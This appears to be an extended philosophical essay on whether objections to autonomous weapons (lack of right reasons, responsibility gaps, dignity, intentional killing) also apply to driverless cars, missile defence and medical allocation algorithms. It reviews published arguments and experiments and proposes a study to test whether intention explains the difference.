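Skerker and colleagues, two of whom helped devise the right-reasons argument, grant that it can also favour machines. A machine that cannot act for the right reasons also cannot act for wrong ones, such as hatred or revenge. If most soldiers killed from evil motives, a concern about motives would favour replacing them with machines. So whether the argument favours human soldiers depends partly on why soldiers kill.

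Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, rejects the argument as unsound. He treats it as an argument that deploying such weapons is impermissible, but Purves and colleagues claim only that there is a reason against deploying them, which other reasons can outweigh, so refuting the stronger claim may not refute their weaker one.

Others look for the right reasons in the people behind the machine. Dombrovszki argues that soldiers follow orders and commanders bear the responsibility, so perhaps only the commander needs the right intention. He regards the machine's resemblance to the sociopath as deliberate, because armies want machines without moral feelings that will follow orders precisely. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) makes the related point that weapons of the near future inherit their goals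 from us and can malfunction but cannot commit war crimes. Purves and colleagues reply that we care about a police officer's motives even when she acts in her official role. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* considers whether a weapon's behaviour could directly express its commanders' reasons, and finds no ground there for preferring human troops, even ideal ones.

Asking about reasons doesn't separate weapons from the other machines. If the reasons of the people behind a machine are enough, all the machines can pass, because people with good reasons can set a car's weights, design a liver score or launch a drone. If those reasons aren't enough, every machine fails whenever it decides who lives.

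The argument about moral reasons might apply to machines that learn their rules but not to those that follow fixed ones. A person can have moral reasons for a rule she understands, but she can hardly have them for a particular outcome that she could neither predict nor explain. The argument would then count against the opaque weapons that Purves and colleagues had in mind, and to some extent against a car that uses a neural network to predict where people will walk.

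### Who answers for the deaths?

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, discuss the best-known example of a responsibility gap, which the philosopher Robert Sparrow published in 2007. An aircraft under the control of a sophisticated AI deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow asks whom we should try instead, and argues that there is nobody:

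1. Nobody may wage war unless someone can fairly answer for the deaths that result.
2. The designers cannot, because they built the machine to learn and could not predict what it would do.
3. The commander cannot, because the machine chose the target, much as a disobedient soldier might.
4. The machine cannot, because it is unable to suffer punishment.
5. There is no one else, so nobody may wage war with such a machine.

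Sparrow adds that a machine complex enough to suffer would probably be a moral agent whose own life mattered, so there would be no moral gain in sending it to war in a soldier's place. The Gradient's more hopeful *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* holds that engineers should want military robots to be able to interpret and respond to human blame, since the robots will certainly make mistakes. Blame would then be useful, but a robot that changes its behaviour when blamed may still not deserve the blame.

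Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, thinks arguments like Sparrow's exaggerate how independent the machines are. He imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank. The child carries the gun and does most of the work, but we blame the adult, who had the idea and can give the orders. He sees a military robot as a similar junior partner. Commanders set its goals and can stop using it, and engineers update it if they are disappointed with its performance. The robot's unpredictability doesn't excuse these people. If somebody knowingly switches on a dangerous device that behaves at random, we blame her for the injuries it causes.

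Simpson and Müller make the same point with child soldiers. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa. Nobody thinks the children's immaturity means that no one is responsible for the killings they committed, because Kony and his lieutenants are responsible.

Nyholm's answer fits some weapons better than others. The drones launched at Zaporizhzhia had no radio link, so no one could call them back. Their commanders could have refused to use the same software again, but that kind of supervision does not protect the people killed in the first strike. That leaves the decision to launch. A commander who launches a weapon knowing that it may choose targets badly is reckless, which seems enough to blame her. If testing gave her good reason to trust it, the case for blaming her is much weaker, and Sparrow's responsibility gap begins to appear.

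### When nobody did anything wrong

Simpson and Müller accept that nobody will be to blame for some deaths, but deny that this rules out the weapons. An engineer has to build a bridge that can withstand the loads and weather it is likely to face. She is to blame if it collapses under an ordinary load because she put too much sand in the concrete, but perhaps nobody is if it collapses in a flood that comes once in 300 years, because the money for a stronger bridge would have done more good elsewhere. Similarly, a drug company may owe compensation for a rare side effect without having done wrong by selling the drug.

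They think a military robot could have a tolerance for failure too, such as one attack on a civilian for every 100 on enemy fighters. No one would be to blame for the civilian deaths that remained, though each would be a tragedy. They require that the robots put the other country's civilians at less risk than a human army would, and that the risk be as low as the technology allows.

The objection Simpson and Müller take most seriously is that an army using robots protects its soldiers by moving the danger onto foreigners. They compare this with the world of *The Wind in the Willows*, where Toad drives and Rat, Mole and Badger walk. The walkers never agreed to the new danger and get nothing from the car. Simpson and Müller answer that foreign civilians already face danger from human soldiers. If human soldiers would kill 1,000 of them in a war and robots would kill 400, the civilians gain,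 even though the army gains more.

The same two conditions are a sensible test for cars, and neither depends on whether the machine is a weapon. Driverless cars that reduced total deaths but killed more pedestrians than human drivers do would fail that test.

### Compensation and punishment

According to Nyholm, it may be harder to say who is responsible for a car than for a military robot, because commanders and military engineers at least belong to one enterprise. A car's owner chooses the destination while the company determines how the car gets there, so each can blame the other. In February 2016 one of Google's cars hit a bus in California, and Google accepted some of the responsibility. That May a Tesla in autopilot mode drove into a lorry, killing the man in the Tesla. Tesla said that the customer was always in control and responsible. Programmers are hard to blame in either field,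 partly because they work in large teams. Dombrovszki adds that the army could put software written for cars into infantry fighting vehicles without the programmers' knowledge.

Writers on cars are still more hopeful of closing the gap than writers on weapons, which is part of the double standard that Dombrovszki complains about. This is partly because the two groups want different things from whoever is responsible. Writers on cars mostly ask who should pay. According to Nyholm, Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin propose that all users of driverless cars share the cost of crashes through compulsory insurance or a tax. Such a scheme can compensate a victim's family without anyone being guilty, but a war crimes court needs a defendant.

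A pedestrian can usually sue in the courts of the country where the car hit her, but a villager whom a foreign army bombs by mistake seldom can. This practical difference only partly justifies the double standard. Nyholm cites John Danaher's worry that people who lose someone to a machine will still want to punish somebody, and insurance does not satisfy that wish. A government could also set up a fund for the victims of its weapons.

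Sparrow himself supports driverless cars, provided they are safer than human drivers. In 2017 he and Mark Howard argued that it should then be illegal for people to drive. So he treats safety as decisive for cars but not for weapons. These positions could be consistent, because his first premise concerns only war. According to Simpson and Müller, he bases the demand for a responsible person on respect for people whom we kill intentionally, and nobody who sends a car to the shops intends to kill anyone. This explanation fits less well when a car steers towards one person to protect another and perhaps no human is to blame. Sparrow can still say that nobody was attacking the person the car steered towards. But then his view depends on the difference between an attack and an accident, and the responsibility gap alone does not rule out autonomous weapons.

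The philosopher Linda Eggert asks what to do if we cannot have both fewer deaths and someone to answer for them. Suppose that human drivers kill 100 people a year in a city and the courts can hold a driver to account for 70 of the deaths. Driverless cars would kill 40, with nobody to blame. Preferring the human drivers for the sake of accountability would mean accepting 60 more deaths. Eggert thinks this would be "fetishistic", since redress matters only because people's rights do, and fewer deaths serve those rights better. If both options led to 40 deaths, though, accountability would be a good reason to keep the human drivers. She also notes that victims may have a claim to compensation even when no one is morally responsible, whereas punishment requires a guilty person.

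Her reasoning also applies to weapons. If autonomous weapons killed far fewer civilians than soldiers do, Sparrow would have to explain why being able to put someone on trial for civilian deaths matters more than the lives the weapons would save. His best answer may be that trials deter future crimes, but that would make his objection contingent on how many lives the deterrent saves.

In missile defence, someone can usually be blamed for a mistake, because a crew operates the system. It is harder to blame the crew when it has a minute to act on a mistaken classification, like the crew that shot down the Tornado. There is hardly any doubt about who is responsible for a liver score, because Ben can complain to the service that publishes the formula. If the service used a model trained on old committee decisions, nobody would have chosen its priorities, and it would be harder for Ben to know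 where to complain.

### Dying at the hands of something that cannot recognise you

Sparrow has since put more weight on dignity. He draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who wrote in 1972 that whatever we do to someone intentionally we must aim at him as a person. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. We may intentionally kill someone in war only if we relate to him as a person and acknowledge what makes him a legitimate target.
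2. When an autonomous weapon selects him, nobody does this. The commander doesn't know that he exists, and the machine cannot recognise anyone as a person.
3. The attack therefore disrespects him, even if he is liable to attack and dies no more painfully than he would from a soldier's bullet.

Sparrow compares killing people with autonomous weapons to treating the enemy like vermin. One reply is that common weapons show no more respect. An artillery crew fires at coordinates and never learns whom it has killed. A cruise missile strikes a building that somebody chose on a map. Simpson and Müller think that only a longing for medieval chivalry could make artillery seem unacceptable today. They argue that what counts as disrespect depends partly on convention. Our culture, for example, treats a punch in the mouth as an insult as well as an injury. They expect people to get used to robots in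 war as they got used to self-checkouts in supermarkets.

That forecast may be wrong. In the 2020 survey by Horowitz and colleagues, people who were more familiar with AI were more supportive of driverless cars, but not of autonomous weapons. And getting used to something doesn't show that it was never disrespectful, since people have grown used to many insults.

The comparison with artillery is stronger. Someone who accepts artillery cannot object to a drone merely because no one identified the individual victim. An artillery officer may decide to kill the people in a particular trench, while a drone's commander decides to kill anyone who fits a description, wherever they are, but this is a difference of degree. For example, an officer who shells a whole valley knows less about her victims than a commander who sends a drone to search one trench.

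Sparrow says that the robot's agency comes between the commander and the victim, so that nobody really decides to kill the victim. Skerker and colleagues object that an ordinary machine doesn't seem able to break that link, since we don't say that a guided missile prevents its user from killing anyone. Only a full moral agent clearly could, and such an agent could recognise the victim as a person. They also argue that using a weapon that spared civilians more reliably than soldiers do would show more respect, at least to the civilians. Sparrow replies that some weapons are evil in themselves, whomever they spare. Skerker and colleagues answer that we condemn poison gas and napalm for causing needless suffering, which an autonomous weapon need not cause. They still see some merit in his complaint, but trace it to an implicit agreement between soldiers about who may target them.

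Premise 1 limits the argument to intentional killing, which excludes cars. It also excludes liver scores, since the service is not attacking Ben when it offers the liver to Anna. A broader principle, that nobody should die through the choice of something that cannot recognise them as a person, would include cars. But it would also favour a drunk driver over a safer machine, because the drunk is capable of recognising a pedestrian as a person, even if he may never see her.

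Recognition matters to patients too, but their complaint isn't about being killed. Participants in Formosa and colleagues' study felt more like objects when an AI decided on their treatment. Missile defence raises the question only when the target has a crew. Even then, a human operator sees the pilot as a dot on a radar screen, which is hardly more respectful than a machine tracking the same plane.

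### Do cars and weapons fall under different principles?

Critics of autonomous weapons can also defend their position with Eggert's account. She holds that morality is a single system for human beings, so the same principles determine when a person may harm an attacker at home and in war. But she thinks the principles for machines differ from machine to machine. A driverless car should minimise harm to everyone, while an autonomous weapon should attack only people who are liable. If she is right, critics do not have to judge the two machines by one standard.

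Eggert also argues that each machine should follow different principles from the human it replaces. A driver may refuse to give up her life for five strangers, but a government that regulates cars owes all its citizens equal concern, so it may have to forbid cars from favouring their passengers. Soldiers often act under fear and pressure, with little idea of who is in front of them, and this may excuse some of them for killing an innocent person. These excuses don't apply to a machine, so she would give it stricter rules than a soldier.

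Eggert's divided principles are a reply to people who think that a weapon needs only to match a soldier's record, or that any rule for cars must suit weapons. They don't settle Dombrovszki's main question, whether a reason for refusing to let machines kill is also a reason for refusing to let them make crash trade-offs, because they cover only what a machine should do once somebody has handed it the decision. When Eggert considers whether to hand the decision over, she treats cars and weapons together and thinks that their inability to grasp moral reasons counts against both.

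The principles may also be less divided than they look. Suppose the rule is that nobody may harm people who are not liable, and that any unavoidable harm to them should be as small as possible. On an ordinary road, where nobody is liable, this rule requires a car to minimise harm. On a battlefield, it requires a weapon to attack only enemy fighters. The requirements differ because enemy fighters can be liable and ordinary road users are not. A critic could still use that difference against weapons, but her objection would then be about the people attacked, and a liable enemy soldier seems to have less of a complaint than a pedestrian who is not liable.

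### The three arguments in each domain

In the table, "applies weakly" means that an argument's premises hold only in some cases, or that they hold but give less reason to reject the machine than to reject an autonomous weapon.

| Argument | Driverless cars | Missile defence | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right reasons | **Applies.** In a crash trade-off the car settles who bears the risk, and it cannot act on moral reasons. | **Applies weakly.** Destroying an empty missile decides nobody's death, but the system may fire at a piloted plane or leave a house undefended. | **Applies weakly.** The liver score understands nothing, but people chose its fixed rule for moral reasons. A learned model would be more exposed. |
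| Responsibility gap | **Applies weakly.** Owner and maker can each blame the other, but insurance can compensate victims without a culprit. | **Applies weakly.** The crew turns the system on and can stop it, though sometimes with only seconds to judge. | **Does not apply** to a published formula, because an identifiable body answers for it. It applies weakly to a model trained on past decisions. |
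| Dignity | **Does not apply.** Nobody is attacking the person whom the car hits. | **Does not apply** to empty missiles. It applies weakly to a piloted plane, which a human operator would also see only as a dot. | **Applies weakly.** Nobody is attacking the patient, but patients may feel that a machine treats them as objects. |

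## Is intentional killing what sets weapons apart?

Sparrow's objections about blame and dignity don't apply to driverless cars, because nobody who sends out a car intends anyone to die. Many people would probably say something similar if pressed. They reject machines that kill when someone intends the death, but tolerate machines that cause deaths nobody wanted or that cannot save everyone. If intention separates the cases, critics of autonomous weapons can consistently accept driverless cars, missile interceptors and liver-transplant scores.

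### Intended and foreseen deaths

The doctrine of double effect goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who argued in the 13th century that a person may kill an attacker if she intends only to save her own life and uses no more force than she needs. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives a later version by Joseph Mangan. It permits an act with one good and one bad effect if:

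1. the act itself is good, or at least neutral;
2. the person intends the good effect and not the bad one;
3. the bad effect is not the means to the good one;
4. the good is important enough to justify accepting the bad.

The standard illustration compares two bomber pilots. One kills civilians to frighten their government into surrender. The other destroys a munitions factory, knowing the blast will kill just as many civilians nearby. Most people condemn the first pilot and many excuse the second. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, explains the difference by asking whether each plan depends on the deaths. If no civilians had died, the second pilot would still have succeeded, but the first would have failed.

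By this test, the drone's commander needs the soldier dead, but a car's swerve towards a cyclist would still succeed if it missed him, and the liver service would welcome Ben's recovery without a transplant. The doctrine therefore divides the machines much as public debate does.

It doesn't excuse every unintended death. The fourth condition still applies, and the philosopher Michael Walzer adds that people who cause foreseen harm must accept some risk or loss themselves to reduce it. A carmaker that could protect pedestrians by making journeys slightly slower, and chose not to, would fail Walzer's condition even though it intended no harm.

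One well-known difficulty with the doctrine is that a commander could say he only wanted the soldier out of action and would have been content with a broken leg. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, because some deaths are so close to the means that denying the intention sounds like a trick. They have not agreed on a solution. Warren Quinn proposed asking whether the agent deliberately involves the victim in something because that involvement serves his purpose. The drone's commander does this to the soldier even if a broken leg would have been enough, while the swerving car doesn't need the cyclist for anything. Quinn holds that such acts need a greater benefit to justify them, so the intention counts against them but can be outweighed.

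People may also call a killing intentional because they already think it was wrong. Joshua Knobe found that people are more willing to say that someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of the result. Suppose a man diverts a runaway trolley away from a rare wildflower and onto a track where it kills a worker. We may be inclined to say that he meant to kill the worker, although we wouldn't say so if he had diverted it to save five people. Likewise, someone's loathing of killer robots may lead her to say that the drone's victims were killed intentionally, and then she can't use that intention to justify her loathing. Asking whether the plan needed the death reduces this risk, since people can answer that without first deciding whether they approve.

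Other philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon, think that an agent's intentions show how well he deliberated, not whether his act was permissible. If they are right, the difference between intended and unintended deaths might explain people's objection to weapons without justifying it.

### The problem of soldiers

Nearly everyone who isn't a pacifist believes soldiers may intentionally kill enemy soldiers. If intending a death were enough to make an attack wrong, a rifleman's attack would be as wrong as a drone's. But the doctrine is usually stated as a ban on intending the death of an *innocent* person, so it doesn't prohibit the rifleman's attack. On Walzer's account, enemy soldiers have no right not to be attacked intentionally.

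The critic therefore needs the stronger claim that whoever kills a person intentionally must have some feature that machines lack. The feature is required only for intentional killing, and its absence makes such a killing wrong. The right-reasons argument is one attempt to identify the feature, but it requires good motives that many soldiers may not have.

Leveringhaus describes two traditions of thought about killing. In one, the permission to kill depends on the target, especially on whether he is liable to be killed. If he is, it makes no difference whether the killer understands anything, so this tradition rules out the stronger claim. The other, which Leveringhaus traces to Aquinas, makes the permission depend on the killer's state of mind. A critic who accepts killing by a rifleman but rejects killing by a drone has to base the objection on the killer, or on the relation between killer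 and target.

### A contract between soldiers

Skerker and colleagues offer an account of that relation. They start from the view that soldiers on both sides of a war have an equal right to attack each other, and argue roughly as follows:

1. A volunteer who joins an army gives up his right not to be attacked, but only to enemy soldiers who follow the rules of war. In return he may attack them.
2. Only someone who can have duties can hold such a permission, because holding it involves judging when to use it and when to refrain.
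3. An autonomous weapon cannot have duties. It has no life to lose and no projects of its own, so it cannot appreciate what a life is worth to the person living it.
4. An officer cannot pass his permission on to the weapon.
5. An officer who sends the weapon after soldiers therefore violates a right that they never gave up.

Skerker and colleagues support the fourth step with everyday examples. A client who lets her accountant read her financial papers has not allowed him to send them to another firm. An executive cannot hand a negotiation to his seven-year-old daughter. They also distinguish between being able to act for moral reasons and actually doing so. A soldier with bad motives still has the ability, so the account doesn't require soldiers to have good ones. Nor does it exclude machines for ever, because soldiers give up their right to whoever is capable of moral understanding, human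 or machine.

Skerker and colleagues' account explains why distance doesn't matter. A missile officer on a submarine never sees the people he kills, but he can think about the gravity of what he has done and knows that an enemy could do the same to him. Leveringhaus doubts that NATO pilots bombing Serbia from 15,000 feet were thinking mainly about the value of human life. That is a good objection to requiring actual reflection, but Skerker and colleagues require only the capacity for it.

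The contract argument's first weakness is that it relies on soldiers having volunteered. Skerker and colleagues set conscripts aside, saying only that including them would require a more complex argument. If a conscript has given up no right, a human rifleman who kills him wrongs him too, and the contract can't explain why being killed by a drone is worse. If he has given up the right because he has a duty to support his country's institutions, then losing it doesn't depend on enlisting.

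The contract is also a model, since no soldier signs it, and we can ask what soldiers would agree to. Suppose a soldier has a 10 per cent chance of dying in a war if both armies use riflemen and a 4 per cent chance if both use autonomous weapons. He has a strong reason to let the enemy's officers use the weapons. Skerker and colleagues would reply that nobody can give up a right to a machine, but he could give it up to the officers and allow them to act through machines. The accountant may send the papers elsewhere only if the client agrees. The example shows that a permission doesn't automatically extend to others, but it leaves open whether soldiers could extend it.

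Skerker and colleagues' objection to autonomous weapons also covers unintended deaths, which is a problem for anyone who wants intention to separate weapons from cars. They say that civilians accept the danger of unintended harm from foreign armies, but only from agents who understand the value of life and will weigh their deaths with reluctance. On this view, a robot that reached the same decision as a careful officer, and killed the same number of bystanders, would still wrong the civilians. If civilians can accept that danger only from someone who understands it, it is hard to see how pedestrians can accept the danger of a driverless car. A critic could answer that pedestrians share in the benefits of safer roads, but then the difference between weapons and cars would be benefit rather than intention.

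Skerker and colleagues offer their account mainly to explain an aversion, and don't expect it to convince people who reject the equality of soldiers. They also accept that an army of trained dogs, children or sadists would wrong a soldier. One of them doesn't share the feeling that death by robot is worse than death by terrorist. They take no position on whether the objection outweighs the lives that autonomous weapons might save.

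### Whose intention is it?

Existing weapons have no intentions in the ordinary sense, so if a drone's victim is killed intentionally, the intention is somebody else's. Leveringhaus imagines a programmer called Tam who instructs a weapon to find and kill enemy soldiers. Tam decides that soldiers in a certain area should die. The machine only chooses among them, and perhaps nobody can explain why it attacked one soldier before another. Leveringhaus compares this with a mortar crew, who also intend to kill enemy soldiers without knowing which ones the shell will hit.

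On this view, an autonomous weapon is like a bomb in the way that matters under the doctrine, because a person intends the death and the weapon intends nothing. Skerker and colleagues concede this for unsophisticated weapons. With these, the enemy officer does the killing and the weapon is only his means, so their contract gives no reason to object. But they argue that a weapon sophisticated enough to recognise surrender and follow the laws of war takes over the task of targeting.

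Skerker and colleagues argue that even a weapon that sophisticated need not be a moral agent, to whom soldiers could give up their right. Soldiers make three kinds of mistake: about facts (taking a camera for a gun), in carrying out a decision (firing a moment too late), and in moral judgment. A machine with no moral judgment at all could still perform better than soldiers overall by avoiding the first two kinds. This doesn't show where a tool ends and a subcontractor begins, but most weapons in use today, such as a gun with a fixed target profile, seem to be tools.

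The designers might also be the ones who intend to kill. Michael Robillard argues that they are responsible for a weapon's killings because it only carries out conditional orders they wrote. Skerker and colleagues reply that soldiers have a relationship with the people who use weapons against them, not with those who design them. Otherwise, soldiers under attack from an aircraft would be allowed to target a retired engineer who had worked on it 30 years before. This is a reason not to target engineers, but it doesn't prove that their intentions never count. If a company programmed its cars to run down gunmen, no commander would be involved, and the company would intend the harm.

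Driverless cars raise a milder form of this question, because it is unsettled which person, if any, counts as doing what the car does. Woollard's *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?* mentions the philosopher Christian List's view that a car could have beliefs and act on them in the sense that a company does. If that is right, a machine might one day have intentions. The critic would still need to say what the machine lacks that soldiers have, because soldiers have intentions too.

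Leveringhaus proposes that autonomous weapons remove the chance to refuse to shoot. Soldiers ordered to shoot have often held their fire out of pity or mercy, while an autonomous weapon that has picked a target carries out its program. A mortar crew also loses control once the shell is in the air, but only for seconds, whereas a drone may search for hours after its commander's last decision.

This proposal fits the original hypothesis better than the contract does. Mercy matters when someone has decided to kill. A car that recalculates its path many times a second never makes such a decision, so it has none to reconsider. The objection is modest, however, because Leveringhaus thinks that soldiers have no right to mercy, so saving enough lives could outweigh the loss of mercy.

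### Four pairs

Besides intention, four other explanations may account for which machine decisions people reject. People may accept a machine's decision if those at risk have consented, are liable, or stand to gain from the system, or they may object whenever a machine targets a person. Comparing pairs of cases can separate these explanations. For each explanation, the table shows which case in each pair would be worse for a machine to decide if that explanation alone were correct.

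| Pair | Intention | Consent | Liability | Benefit | Person as target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A weapon hits an empty munitions truck, or a soldier | Soldier | Neither, if he volunteered and accepted such weapons | Neither | Soldier | Soldier |
| A car swerves into a bystander, or rams an attacker | Ramming | Ramming, if road users accept the risk of a swerve | Swerving | Ramming | Ramming |
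| An interceptor hits a missile, or an attacking plane with a crew | Neither, if the plan needs only the plane destroyed | Neither, if the crew volunteered and accepted such weapons | Neither | Plane | Neither, if the plane counts as the target |
| A score ranks a patient last, or a system switches off a ventilator to give it to someone else | Neither | Switching off, unless the patient agreed beforehand | Neither | Neither, if both rules improve everyone's chances | Neither |

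If nobody is in the truck, the case is easy because nobody dies. If a driver is inside and the commander wants only to destroy the munitions, the driver's death is a side effect, so a machine has no special reason based on intention to hold back. If we judge by liability instead, the answer is the same when the driver is a soldier, but the strike is wrong when he is a civilian whom the army forced to drive.

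The July strike on Zaporizhzhia, in which the drone apparently hit the apartment building by mistake, is harder to explain by intention. If critics of autonomous weapons objected only to intended killing, this strike would trouble them less than an accurate attack on a soldier. Leveringhaus thinks unintended harm is the *more* serious moral problem with these weapons. He doubts that a machine could reliably tell who is a legitimate human target, so he expects armies to use autonomous weapons against tanks, submarines and radar stations. An autonomous submarine might then mistake a boat full of refugees for a warship, or a robot that a child once hit with a stone might learn to treat children as threats. He considers it reckless to use such unpredictable weapons near civilians, though they might be acceptable somewhere very remote. His objection depends on the weapons being unpredictable,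 so it would also apply to an unpredictable car.

The most informative case is a car that rams an attacker. Suppose a gunman is firing into a crowd and an empty driverless car could stop him by running him over. In another street, a driverless car can avoid five pedestrians only by swerving into a bystander. For a human driver, ramming the gunman is much easier to defend, because the gunman is liable and the bystander has done nothing. If people were more disturbed by the car that rams the gunman than by the one that hits the bystander, they would be applying a special rule to machines that kill on purpose. None of the surveys and experiments described so far tested this comparison.

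Quinn's version of the doctrine avoids the dispute over whether the gunman's death is only a side effect of stopping him, because the car deliberately involves him in its plan whether or not he dies.

Judging weapons by intention permits more than many critics would like. The crew of the ship's gun doesn't need the attacking plane's pilot dead, because the ship is just as safe if he ejects. The same reasoning allows autonomous weapons to attack occupied tanks, provided that the commander wants only the tanks destroyed.

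Suppose the plane is a transport carrying 100 soldiers, and the commander wants them dead. A rule against targeting people, like the one the ICRC proposes, could treat this as an attack on an object because the interceptor still aims at an aircraft, depending on how the treaty defined a target. A rule against machines that carry out intended killings would forbid it. Anyone who objects to the intention should therefore want a wider ban than one based on what the sensors detect.

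Intention does not distinguish the ventilator case from the liver case. A hospital that moves Carl's ventilator to Dana would be glad if he survived without it, just as the liver service would be glad if Ben recovered. If switching off the ventilator still seems worse, the reason must be something else, such as the difference between killing and letting die or the fact that Carl never agreed.

In medicine, a patient's consent can lead people to accept an intended death even when no machine is involved. In terminal sedation, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, doctors keep a dying patient unconscious to relieve pain they cannot otherwise treat, and give him no food or water. Timothy Quill and two colleagues argued in 1997 that the doctrine of double effect, consistently applied, would forbid this, because doctors withdraw life-prolonging treatment in order to hasten death. Many people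 accept it because the patient wants it, and to him an earlier death may not be a harm. If he can make the intended death permissible by asking a doctor for it, a critic of machines has to explain why he couldn't also ask a machine. Laakasuo and colleagues name the patient's autonomy as one of two factors that influence whether people judge an AI doctor more harshly than a human one.

### What experiments have varied

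No published experiment seems to have varied whether a death was intended, kept the machine the same, and asked whether a machine should make the decision. Swiderska and Kuester's *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents* came close to meeting the first two conditions. Participants read about robots that harmed someone either on purpose or by accident, and a third experiment compared robots and humans with good or bad intentions. But the studies measured how much of a mind people attributed to the robots, not whether people thought robots should be allowed to decide.

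Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, varied something close to intention. In three experiments, they gave 626 students one or both of two trolley problems. In the switch problem, a railway worker or an AI program can divert a trolley from five people onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge problem, the worker or the program can stop the trolley only by pushing someone in front of it. Pushing uses the victim as a means, while the death on the side track is a side effect. If people especially object to machines that kill intentionally, their judgments of the human and the AI should differ more in the footbridge problem.

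The table gives the average ratings of how permissible it was to divert the trolley or push the victim, from 0 to 100.

| Problem | Experiment | Human | AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | First (195 students) | 61.1 | 58.0 | 3.1 |
| Switch | Third (236 students) | 54.5 | 51.2 | 3.3 |
| Footbridge | Second (194 students) | 40.9 | 34.4 | 6.5 |
| Footbridge | Third | 38.2 | 40.9 | −2.7 |

The gap was about three points in both switch experiments and changed direction between the two footbridge experiments. Each average has a standard error of three to four points, so all of these gaps could be due to chance. When Zhang and colleagues combined the ratings for acting and for doing nothing, they found the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts. In the first experiment, people blamed the AI more than the human in the switch problem (44 against 32). In the second, people judged the two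 alike in the footbridge problem.

The results are weak evidence against the hypothesis. Pushing a person is also more physically violent than pulling a switch, and it is hard to imagine how a program would push anyone. Participants rated what the AI did, whereas Bigman and Gray asked whether a machine should be the one to decide. In the third experiment, students thought doing nothing in the switch problem was less permissible for the AI than for the human (49 against 63). They may have been objecting to the AI being in charge at all.

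Research on how people judge machines gives another reason for doubt. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) reports that people judge humans more by their intentions and machines more by outcomes. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* cites evidence that people consider a human's harmful act more intentional than the same act by an AI, and shift the blame for the AI's act to its designers. If so, describing a drone as "wanting" to kill may have little effect on people's judgments, and the intention they care about is probably the commander's.

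People also object to machines making decisions where nobody intends a death. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* describes research in which people accepted a human nurse's decision to medicate a patient by force but rejected the same decision by a machine. They accepted either one disobeying an order that might violate the patient's autonomy. This suggests that overriding someone's consent matters more when a machine does it. In a sea rescue scenario, people condemned a robot for saving two drunk people who had caused the accident instead of one innocent victim, but accepted either choice from a human lifeguard. The person left behind died because nobody saved him, so intention can't explain the difference, but the fault of the two who were saved might.

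Who benefits may also affect how people feel about crashes. In the second experiment of *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, a car saved either the person inside it or two pedestrians. Participants reported more guilt, shame and disgust when it saved the occupant, perhaps because the choice looked selfish. But saving the occupant also meant two deaths instead of one, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of who benefits from the effect of how many people die.

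### An experiment that would settle it

A better test would change only the army's intention. An army drone destroys a truck, and the blast kills the driver, an enemy soldier. In one version, the army wants to destroy the ammunition in the truck, knows that the driver will probably die, and would be content if he escaped. In the other, it wants the driver dead because only he knows the route for the next convoy, and the ammunition doesn't matter. In each version, either a human operator or the drone's software selects the truck and fires, which makes four stories. Each participant reads one story and rates, from 1 to 5, whether the operator or software in it should make such decisions.

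Let *H* be the average rating for the human and *M* the average for the machine. The quantity to measure is how much wider the gap between them becomes when the death is intended:

*D* = (*H* − *M*, death intended) − (*H* − *M*, death a side effect)

If people have a special objection to machines that carry out intended killings, *D* will be above zero. If they dislike machine decisions in general, *M* will be lower than *H* in both versions, but *D* will be about zero. If they dislike intended killing whoever does it, both ratings will be lower by about the same amount when the killing is intended, and *D* will again be about zero. A single comparison between two drones could not distinguish these possibilities.

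Such an experiment needs many participants, because *D* is a difference between two differences. Bigman and Gray's ratings had a standard deviation of about one point. With that much variation, detecting a *D* of 0.3 four times out of five would take about 350 people per story, or 1,400 in all. Bigman and Gray's ratings of the drone computer were also so near the bottom of the scale that they had little room to fall. Researchers would need to avoid this, perhaps by saying that the strike harmed no civilians. Disapproval can change how people describe intentions, so researchers should check with a separate group that readers understood what the army wanted.

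Further versions could test the rival explanations. The driver could be a volunteer, a conscript or a civilian acting under threat, which would vary consent and liability while keeping the army's aim the same. In a civilian version, the car could stop a gunman either by blocking his path, killing him as a side effect, or by running him down. If the same participants answered both the military and the civilian versions, researchers could see whether people who object to intended killing by a drone also object to it by a car.

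## Which other decisions should be kept from advanced AI on these grounds?

If the only objection is that machines must not carry out intended killings, we have little reason to keep other decisions from AI. That objection would rule out weapons aimed at people, and perhaps a robot doctor's lethal injection, but it would still allow machines to sentence prisoners and ration electricity. If we object because machines lack understanding, or because nobody can answer for their mistakes, the objection also covers sentencing and rationing, even when nobody dies. An objection based on legitimate authority, meaning the right to decide for other people regardless of how well one decides, may cover them too.

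Many people seem to hold one of the broader objections. The local officials, for example, objected more to AI in sentencing than to AI in the use of force.

### Moral receptiveness

Eggert uses the term *moral receptiveness* for what present AI systems lack when they decide whom to harm. It has three parts:

1. **Seeing moral features.** The decider recognises, for example, that someone in the road has a right not to be harmed and is more than an obstacle with a cost attached.
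2. **Reasoning about them.** The decider can weigh values that conflict, justify the trade-off and cope with a situation that nothing prepared it for.
3. **Caring to get them right.** The decider wants to do the right thing and is troubled by the chance of getting it wrong.

The third part is the most demanding, because Eggert thinks some decisions ought to be difficult. If you can save only one of two people, you lose something real even when you choose correctly, and a decision-maker who finds the choice as easy as arithmetic has failed to recognise that loss.

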